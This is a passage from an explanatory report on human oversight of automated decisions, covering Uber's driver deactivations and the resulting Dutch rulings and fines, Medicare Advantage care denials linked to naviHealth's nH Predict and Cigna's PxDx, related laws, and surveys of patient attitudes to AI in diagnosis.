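Uber told drivers little about why it had deactivated them. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 ruling, describes what it told four drivers deactivated for fraud. Uber had stated in its privacy notice, in general terms, that it used automated decision-making to deactivate people who committed fraud. Each driver then got a message that his account was closed, but only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final.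 In an August 2020 email quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), Uber added that it might notify the police if the conduct could be a crime.

### The fine of August 2026

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, took the complaints of more than 170 Uber drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority led the investigation and fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, and only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

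The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case involving 171 French complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about those decisions. According to the Board, Uber has since stopped both violations. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final decision.

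CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. If so, the case was fairly easy in one respect, because nobody had to decide how much human involvement is enough.

Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, instead reports Uber as saying that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. This is a journalist's paraphrase and may just be loose wording, but Uber's own records ought to show whether it ever automated permanent deactivations.

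The number of drivers affected by automated suspensions is almost certainly larger than 126 and could be much larger. That figure covers one year out of five and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out temporary suspensions for fraud. The authority has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which sounds excessive, but the amount per driver falls if more drivers are counted. The authority also based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, so a company of Uber's size would face a large fine even if it had harmed fairly few people.

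Uber's point about brief suspensions may matter more on appeal, because a short block may not be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. For a driver who earns €120 on a normal day and rents his car for €250 a week, a two-hour block would cost perhaps €30. A four-day block would cost him €480, and he would still owe the rent. Even if suspensions are usually brief, many could still last for days. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

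The fine came six years after the complaint and does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them.

### Two employees in Kraków

Uber did have people look at permanent deactivations for fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether their involvement was real.

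Uber described a two-stage process. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then examined the case. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated the driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the earlier proceedings. Uber's internal rules also required them to consider facts besides the software's output, so that they could confirm or rule out fraud. On paper this is a strong check before deactivation, because either employee could prevent it by disagreeing. The district court accepted Uber's description in 2021.

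For three of the four drivers, the Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that employees had a real role in the decisions. It found that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how they influenced the decisions, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The employees worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

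Uber's internal rules could not fill these gaps, because they show only what employees should have done. The requirement that two people agree is also a weaker safeguard than it seems if both look at the same alert. If the alert is wrong because a driver changed phones, neither can find this out without asking the driver.

An override rate, the share of flagged drivers whom employees cleared, would have helped the court. If the software had flagged 1,000 drivers and employees had cleared 150, Uber could have shown that its check changed outcomes. If they had cleared none, the court would have needed to see some of the files. No such figure seems to have come out of the case, so it is still unknown how often Uber's employees cleared a driver whom the software had wrongly flagged.

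The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before it deactivated his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. He was also the driver whose message had explained what he was accused of. It is sensible for a court to look for an interview, since it gives the driver a chance to mention the new phone. But the interviewer may have had no power to change the decision, or may have already made up his mind. If an interview alone is enough, a company could avoid Article 22 by giving each driver a five-minute phone call. BDK Advokati's comment on the case sets a higher standard, under which the person must be competent and authorised to change the decision and must base it on all the relevant data.

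The court ruled on how Uber had made its decisions and what it had to disclose, not on whether the drivers had committed fraud. The ruling therefore does not establish that the other three were innocent, although Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases on the drivers' behalf, says they were.

### How the drivers got the question into court

The drivers relied mainly on requests for their own data. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. It also entitles them to know whether the company makes automated decisions about them, and to meaningful information about the logic and consequences of those decisions. The drivers asked Uber for this and sued when it refused.

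The requests worked because Uber had to defend its refusal, even though they did not produce a document proving that the employees in Kraków had done nothing. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch academic's note on the rulings, explains that the court read the right to an explanation narrowly, limiting it to solely automated decisions. Uber could therefore withhold an explanation if people had really made the decisions, but it then had to tell the court what those people had done. The drivers had little more evidence than Ruth has with her bank, but three of them won because the court expected Uber to provide the evidence it held.

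Uber also argued that its fraud detection methods were trade secrets, and that drivers who understood them could get around them. This argument has some merit, since a driver who knows that the software ignores detours of less than two kilometres can add 1.9 kilometres to every trip without being flagged. But Uber could tell a driver which of his trips looked suspicious without publishing the threshold. The court similarly held that companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate. Companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each one carried, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

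Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory but objects to the narrow reading, because in many cases a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm, and the people affected have just as much interest in an explanation. Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in 2020 in a case that was not fully automated, whereas in the Netherlands the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get one.

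### Pay, work and the Ola ruling

The court gave two other rulings on the same day about smaller, routine decisions, one involving Uber and the other Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company with drivers in Britain. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for its drivers, kept profiles of their earnings, and used both in allocating work. The court ordered it to give the drivers meaningful information about this. In 2021, a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, in a case that included automated deductions from drivers' pay. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described that judgment as the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

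Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and distribute rides. A single fare is hardly a significant decision, but the court pointed out that the pricing system applies to every passenger, and that these successive decisions determine what a driver earns. A driver who makes 6,000 trips a year would lose €3,000 if the software set each fare 50 cents too low. Drivers are unlikely to appeal over 50 cents, and it would be impractical for an employee to review every fare. Explaining the formula is more useful, because a union can check it for thousands of drivers at once.

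The drivers also won access to the internal profiles and performance tags that the companies kept on them. The court rejected Ola's argument that the involvement of a union and a campaign group made the requests an abuse of the drivers' data rights. That part of the ruling may matter a good deal in practice, since few drivers could have taken two international companies to court on their own.

### What the drivers got, and how late

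In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation. The court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, in a dispute over the dismissal of two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Another year of non-compliance would cost about €1.5 million, which a company might be willing to pay if it thinks its fraud detection depends on secrecy.

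Uber also made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to get their data through ordinary requests, which was part of the reason for the €10 million fine, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

| Decision | What it gave the drivers |
|---|---|
| Default judgment, April 2021 | An order to restore six accounts, with compensation |
| Court of Appeal rulings, April 2023 | Data and reasons for three deactivated drivers; explanations of pay and work allocation for others |
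| Penalty ruling, October 2023 | €584,000, because Uber had not complied |
| Fine, August 2026 | No money; Uber had changed its practices |

These cases reached the public through lawyers and campaigners, who presumably picked drivers with strong stories, so they can't show how common wrongful deactivations were. They do show fairly clearly that the drivers lacked a chance to answer the allegations against them. James Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, complained above all that workers could not even find out exactly what the allegations were. In experiments on hiring and loans, participants wanted a chance to be heard even though they had nothing at stake, and these drivers had much more reason to want one. Some had put money into their work, and the court noted that they could no longer recoup their investments through the app and that their taxi licences might be affected.

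Speed mattered at least as much, because a driver who needs the income to pay his rent needs his case reviewed within days, and an accurate judgment three years later is a poor substitute. The most useful remedy for Abdalla would probably have been an employee he could reach on the first day who could see the sign-in records and unblock him, followed by payment for the hours he had lost. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. How well this works depends on how fast the reviewers answer and how often they change the outcome.

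### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 for people who work through companies like Uber. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so what drivers can demand will depend on what each country passes and when.

The best-known provision of the EU Platform Work Directive is a presumption that platform workers are employees, which the company can rebut. This could matter a great deal for deactivated drivers, because employees generally have protection against unfair dismissal. But courts have not always accepted that drivers are employees. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber drivers were independent contractors, and France had reached a similar conclusion in July 2025, according to Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*. The Dutch court gave weight to signs of entrepreneurship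 such as working across several platforms.

The Directive's rules on automated decisions generally apply to self-employed drivers too. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The company must give the driver written reasons and a contact person to discuss the decision with. If the driver asks for a review, the company must normally answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, compensate the driver.

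The Directive goes further than Article 22 and would have helped the driver whom Uber interviewed. He lost because a human had been involved, but the Directive requires human involvement and still entitles the driver to reasons and a review. Uber could no longer answer a request for an explanation by pointing to its employees in Kraków. The rule also covers temporary suspensions, so it would prohibit even brief automatic blocks for suspected fraud, like those that led to the 2026 fine.

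If a stranger is using a driver's account, passengers may be in danger, and an immediate automatic block is a reasonable response. Under the Directive, however, a person must approve the block, so Uber has to keep someone on duty overnight or leave the account active until somebody arrives. Legislators could instead have protected passengers by allowing automatic blocks for a few hours and requiring companies to pay drivers for the lost time if they turned out to have done nothing wrong.

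Companies could also satisfy the rule in name only. Uber always said that two people made its fraud decisions. The Directive is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to give the people who oversee automated decisions the competence, training and authority to override them, and by protecting those people from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This addresses reviewers' motivation more directly than the AI Act does, since a reviewer who clears a driver against the software's recommendation has less to fear if the decision turns out to be wrong. National authorities would still have to find out what the reviewers actually do. They could start with the points on which Uber's evidence failed: who the reviewers were, whether they spoke to the driver, and how many drivers they had cleared.

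Abdalla and most of the other drivers who sued in Amsterdam worked in Britain, where the Directive does not apply. The British Parliament has since made it easier for companies to automate significant decisions.

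## Medicare patients refused nursing care

American insurers that refuse to pay for a stay in a nursing facility must let the patient appeal. Most patients whose admission is refused never do, although those who appeal nearly always win.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, while in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to provide the benefits. The Medicare Rights Center, an advice and campaign group, points out that this amount stays the same however much care members use, so an insurer saves money on every stay it refuses. This includes stays that patients don't need, and Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly because it expected private insurers to be better at avoiding them.

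One of the insurers' main tools is prior authorisation, where the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives care. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members have a plan that requires it for skilled nursing facilities, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. These facilities take people who no longer need to be in hospital but still need daily nursing or therapy, for example after a stroke or a broken hip. A stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023.

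### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, leaves much of this work to its subsidiary naviHealth, which also works for other insurers. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes how naviHealth reviews a stay. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, review requests for admission and then check at intervals whether patients still need to stay. A coordinator may approve care but not refuse it. If she can't establish that the stay is medically necessary, she passes the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians, for a decision.

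The coordinators also have a program called nH Predict. It compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will get, how far she will recover, how much help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to go back to hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, puts the number of earlier patients at about six million.

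Suppose the estimate for a woman with a broken hip is 17 days. It describes people like her, many of whom will have stayed longer. No one can tell from it whether this woman, who lives alone at the top of two flights of stairs, can safely go home on day 18.

UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the estimate to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care, and to help choose when to review the stay. It says that medical directors don't rely on the estimate when they refuse care. Even if this is true, the program could affect when a patient loses her coverage. If the estimate leads the coordinator to review the case on day 15, a physician may end the coverage on day 17, whereas a longer estimate might have delayed the review by a week. The effect may be small, since coordinators can set other dates and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

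### Gene Lokken's refusal

Gene Lokken, 91, entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He then moved to a nursing facility, and in early July he was having physical therapy. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

An insurer that wants to stop paying for a stay must give the patient written notice at least two days ahead. To get a fast appeal, the patient must ask for one by noon on the day before coverage ends. A patient who learns on Monday that coverage ends on Wednesday has until noon on Tuesday. A review organisation that works for Medicare, not the insurer, then looks at the records and normally decides by the day coverage ends.

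This is much faster than anything the Uber drivers had, but it is a lot to ask of a 91-year-old with a broken leg. A relative often has to find the notice, make the call and get a doctor to support the appeal, all within about a day. A patient who loses can ask for another review and later go to an administrative law judge, but he must pay for his own bed from Thursday while he waits.

Lokken's family appealed and lost, as ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reported. They then paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he was injured, that the denials were appealed and that it did not cover his later care, but it does not admit that it should have.

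The procedure is different when the insurer refuses to approve a patient's admission to a facility. The insurer has 72 hours to answer an urgent request and another 72 hours to decide the first appeal, which it handles itself. The patient may wait in the hospital for most of a week, or give up and go home. Winning the appeal may not be much use once she is home and a relative has taken leave to look after her.

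### The Inspector General's figures

The best official figures are about refused admissions, so they don't cover cases like Lokken's. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the US health department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). It examined requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Those insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

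The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials they reconsidered. NaviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

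Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers denied 120. About 98 of those patients never appealed. About 22 did, and about 21 of their appeals succeeded.

As with the appeals at Ruth's bank, the 95% covers only the denials that somebody contested. The table shows how the total changes with different assumptions about the other 98, if every reversal corrected an error and every denial that was upheld on appeal was right.

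| Share of the unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 120 | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17% |
| A quarter | 45 | 38% |
| Half | 70 | 58% |
| 95%, as among the appeals | 114 | 95% |
| All | 119 | 99% |

The figures give no reason to prefer one row over another, because they don't show whether the 98 patients needed the care. Doctors presumably put their effort into the cases they expect to win, which would make the unappealed denials better founded than the appealed ones. But the patients who don't appeal may be too ill to do it or have no family nearby, and they could need nursing care more than anyone. With a million requests instead of a thousand, the range would still run from 17% to 99%.

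Even the 17% depends on treating a reversal as proof of an error. If a hospital left the therapist's notes out of its first request and sent them with the appeal, the insurer could have been right both times. An insurer may also give in because arguing costs more than it is worth. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. A rate that high makes it hard to tell whether the insurer reviewed the appeals carefully or had a policy of approving anyone who appealed.

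The two possibilities have much the same effect on patients who don't appeal. At $16,000 a stay, 98 unappealed denials would save insurers about $1.6 million for every 1,000 requests. The real saving is smaller, since many of these patients will have had home care or extra days in hospital instead. An insurer that refused care in the hope that people wouldn't appeal would profit, but the figure doesn't show that any insurer does this.

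Narrowing the range requires reviewing the files of patients who didn't appeal. The Inspector General plans a similar review, described in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), which will use medical records to find out how often insurers denied admissions that met Medicare's rules. If doctors read a random sample of 100 unappealed denials and judged 40 of them wrong, the estimate for all denials would be about 50%, subject to sampling error.

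Two other results suggest that something besides medical need affects who is approved. The insurer with the highest denial rate refused 23% of requests, and the one with the lowest refused 0.4%. Differences in how sick members are, or in how strong hospitals' requests are, seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. Insurers also denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. They may have assumed that residents already have nursing care available, though ordinary residential care doesn't include daily therapy after a hip replacement.

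### Did the algorithm make these denials?

The Inspector General's study counts decisions by insurer and contractor, so the 97% figure is for naviHealth as a whole. The company's staff, training, instructions and software could all have contributed to it, and the study does not show that the software did.

UnitedHealth goes further and says that nH Predict had no part in these denials. According to the UnitedHealth Group memorandum, coordinators stopped using the program for any part of prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the month that the Inspector General studied, and medical directors never relied on it to refuse an admission. These claims rest on declarations from the company's own witnesses, which no court has tested at trial. But the Inspector General's study contains no evidence that the program was in use, so it does not support blaming the program for the 97%.

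NaviHealth can evidently turn down most requests for some kinds of care without a program that predicts the length of stay. It denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, which take patients with complex medical needs, and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, according to a companion study reported by Becker's. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. Both cost more than nursing facilities, which an insurer can often offer instead, so one would expect more refusals.

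The best evidence against the program comes from a US Senate investigation, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since 2019, when the insurer began using the contractor naviHealth and its software, nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth adopted both at once, the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

The right remedy depends on whether software or physicians cause the refusals, although the patient has to leave the facility either way. If the cause is physicians working with poor instructions or incomplete files, banning the software would prevent almost none of the refusals.

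### What the Lokken lawsuit alleges

Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. Most of the claims about nH Predict in the press, including the "90% error rate", come from their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). UnitedHealth denies nearly all of these claims, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

The central allegation is that UnitedHealth used the program's predictions in place of doctors' judgement. The complaint says that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from a prediction, even when the patient had good reason to stay longer, according to the ClassAction.org summary *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted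 length.

A target like this could turn an estimate into a decision even if nobody programmed the software to refuse care. For example, a coordinator with 30 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, would have 600 predicted days and, if the target applies to her patients as a group, 6 days to spare. If two patients each needed four extra days, she would exceed the target and have to send somebody else home early or explain herself to her manager. She can't refuse care herself, but she can refer more cases to a physician who can. Whether anything like this happened is in dispute.

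The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth knew the program had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as quoted in a law firm's note, AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so, like the Inspector General's 95%, it doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. The problem is worse here because if 0.2% of patients appeal, 1,000 denials produce two appeals, and the other 998 denials could be right or wrong. The Inspector General found an appeal rate of 18%, though for admissions in a single month. The two appeal rates describe different decisions, and quoting them together as one finding mixes an allegation with an official statistic.

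### A case about a promise

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws on which it relied. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract survived. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on coverage, and the surviving claims depend on whether it kept that promise.

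The court may have to decide how much a person must contribute to a decision before it counts as theirs, which is close to what the Amsterdam court decided about Uber's employees in Kraków. It won't decide whether Lokken needed more therapy. If a physician signed every refusal but generally accepted the predicted date, UnitedHealth could argue that a physician made the decision, and the families could argue that he only signed it. It would help to know how many times medical directors approved care that a coordinator had doubted, but neither side has provided a number so far.

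The families may get some of the evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it and whether it designed the program to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators, what savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, and what its internal AI Review Board did about the program. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. For this dispute, the personnel records are probably more useful than the code, because they should show whether a coordinator who ignored the estimate got into trouble.

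The order left open whether the program makes coverage decisions. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and moved the deadline for the families' expert evidence to 14 October 2026. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), which set the previous timetable, gave the families until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action for all affected members, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may also be postponed.

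The new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages for a price that a regulator has approved. It matters because *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) sets out, as one of the families' theories, that members paid too much for their insurance. If a plan without real physician review was worth $10 a month less than members paid, somebody who belonged to it for three years would get $360. The total might be large for UnitedHealth, but each payment would cover little of the loss of a family that has spent $143,000. The families are also asking, as an alternative, for compensation for the breach of contract itself.

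Three patients, Frank Perry, Carol Clemens and William Hull, were suing in their own names in April 2024. All three have since died, and their estates have taken over their claims.

### Cigna's one-second denials

The naviHealth dispute is partly about whether physicians made the decisions at all, while at Cigna, another large insurer, it is undisputed that doctors signed the denials. A lawsuit there concerns PxDx, a system that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. According to the complaint, as HEALTH CARE un-covered describes it, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

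If this is accurate, it is a clear example of a nominal check, since a doctor can't even open a file in one second.

Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also says the tool doesn't stop anyone from getting care, because it is used after treatment. That last point distinguishes it from Lokken's case, although a patient may still have to pay the bill.

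Cigna's defence is somewhat convincing for very simple rules. If a plan pays for a certain test only with one of twelve diagnoses, and the claim lists a different one, most doctors who opened the file would reach the same result. But then whoever drew up the list made the decision, and the doctor's signature only gives the impression that somebody considered the patient. A doctor who signs without opening the file also can't notice that a clerk typed the wrong code.

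### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Legislators have responded mainly by requiring that a clinician make the decision to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to decide. The law also says that a tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely only on data about a group. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation. (Neither law is about the AI that doctors use in making a diagnosis.)

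Neither would have helped Lokken much. States have very little power over Medicare Advantage, for the same reason that Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit. Federal rules already require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also told insurers in 2024 that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

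UnitedHealth says it already works this way and only physicians refuse care. If so, physicians made the naviHealth denials of June 2024, and insurers reversed 97% of those that patients appealed. This is fairly strong evidence that putting a clinician in charge isn't enough to get the first decision right, whatever the reason for the reversals. A physician with an incomplete file will refuse patients who qualify, whether the recommendation comes from a program or a nurse.

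The state laws are more useful against the practice alleged at Cigna, where denials were signed in batches. Arizona's requirement of an individual review would rule that out if somebody checked, and a regulator could do so by asking for the computer records, which show how long each file was open. But the laws don't cover less obvious ways that software might influence a decision. They don't apply to an estimate that only sets the date of the next review, because it doesn't deny anything, or to a target for the average length of stay, because it isn't an AI tool.

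Most of these laws treat refusals more strictly than approvals, which seems sensible. An insurer loses about $16,000 when software wrongly approves a stay, so it has good reason to investigate the error. But when the software wrongly refuses a stay, the patient bears most of the loss, and the insurer may never hear about it.

The federal government is introducing AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare, where prior authorisation has been rare. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies assess the requests with AI and other tools, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. CMS pays the companies a share of what their refusals save.

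This last feature undermines the safeguard. The clinician may have the training, the file and the authority, but the company that employs or hires her earns more when she refuses. That doesn't prove she will refuse too often, and some of these services are overused. But wrong refusals also save money, so CMS can't judge the pilot by its savings. CMS would need the same kind of file review that the Inspector General is planning for Medicare Advantage.

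The Inspector General has also asked CMS to regularly collect data on every Medicare Advantage request, including the type of service and the contractor, and to investigate problems with the first reviews of nursing-facility requests. CMS did not say whether it agreed with the recommendations on nursing facilities.

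## Doctors and patients when AI advises on diagnosis

If human review of AI works anywhere, it should work in radiology. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are better placed to check software than most of the people described so far. They have years of training, see the images the software analyses, and can reach their own conclusions without asking a manager. They also gain little from favouring one answer over another, unlike a health insurer, which saves money when its physicians refuse care.

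Software of this kind is already common. By 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved more than 950 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this count, along with a rise in the share of American physicians who use AI from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024.

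### One scan and two opinions

In a hypothetical case, Samuel falls off a ladder and hits his head. The hospital takes a CT scan, a set of X-ray images that show the brain in slices. Software searches the images for bleeding and flags any scan that looks suspicious. A radiologist then reads the images and writes a report, and the emergency doctor relies on the report to decide whether to treat Samuel or send him home.

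| Software | Radiologist | If Samuel has a bleed | If he has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a bleed | Reports a bleed | He gets treatment | He spends a night in hospital for nothing |
| Flags a bleed | Reports no bleed | He goes home with a bleed that the software found | She has spared him a false alarm |
| Flags nothing | Reports a bleed | She has caught what the software missed | She has raised a false alarm herself |
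| Flags nothing | Reports no bleed | He goes home with a bleed that both missed | He goes home, correctly |

The radiologist overrides the software when she dismisses a flag or reports a bleed that it missed. Samuel hears only her conclusion. He may not know that software analysed his scan, let alone that its result differed from hers. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* that patients don't always get the chance to consent to the use of AI.

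However, some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress among radiologists. If Samuel goes home with a bleed that the software flagged and later sues, his lawyer may find the flag. So he is most likely to learn that the radiologist and the software disagreed after the disagreement has harmed him.

He also has little reason to ask for a review before then. Ruth knew there was something to contest because her bank sent her a refusal. The most dangerous mistake about Samuel's scan would be to miss an illness, and he would then be told that the scan was clear.

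### How much patients want a doctor in charge

Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023, about half of them in radiology departments. They asked patients who should make a diagnosis if AI were about as accurate as doctors. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted doctors and AI to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, 6.6% wanted doctors alone, and 6.9% wanted AI to have the final say or to work alone.

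The question assumed equal accuracy, so these patients apparently had another reason to want a doctor in charge, unless they didn't believe the assumption. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because 42.9% said in another question that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. Many patients who would trust the software therefore still preferred that a doctor decide.

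Patients in poor health were much more sceptical. About 27% of those who described their health as very poor had an extremely negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 1.3% of those in very good health. An average across all patients is therefore a poor guide to the views of those who depend most on a diagnosis.

The 72.9% is not a world average either, because hospital staff gave the questionnaire to whoever was there and willing. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a more representative sample of 1,518 British adults. Of these, 97.4% supported diagnosis by a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue for diseases such as cancer, with help from AI, while 59.8% did not support a cancer diagnosis by AI alone. The survey dates from November 2022, and people have had a lot more contact with AI since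 then.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested what information makes patients more willing to use an AI device. They showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. For each pair, the patients chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each piece of information added to a device's chance of being chosen.

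| Information on the label | Willingness to use | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's provider has verified the results | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| What the device adds to usual care | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| High rather than low accuracy | 14.9 | 16.6 |
| Approval by a regulator | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Endorsement by experts | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Validation on outside data rather than internal data | 3.6 | 2.8 |
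| Safety checks before problems arise rather than after | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Verification by a doctor or other provider had the largest estimated effect on willingness to use the device, though its lead over the next item is within the margin of error. It raised willingness by 30 points among patients aged 55 and over and by about 13 points among younger adults.

Side-by-side choices can exaggerate preferences, as in the hiring experiment, but Zhu and colleagues also showed patients four labels one at a time. Verification again increased trust and willingness to use the device. It was the only item that clearly made patients more likely to say the label helped them decide.

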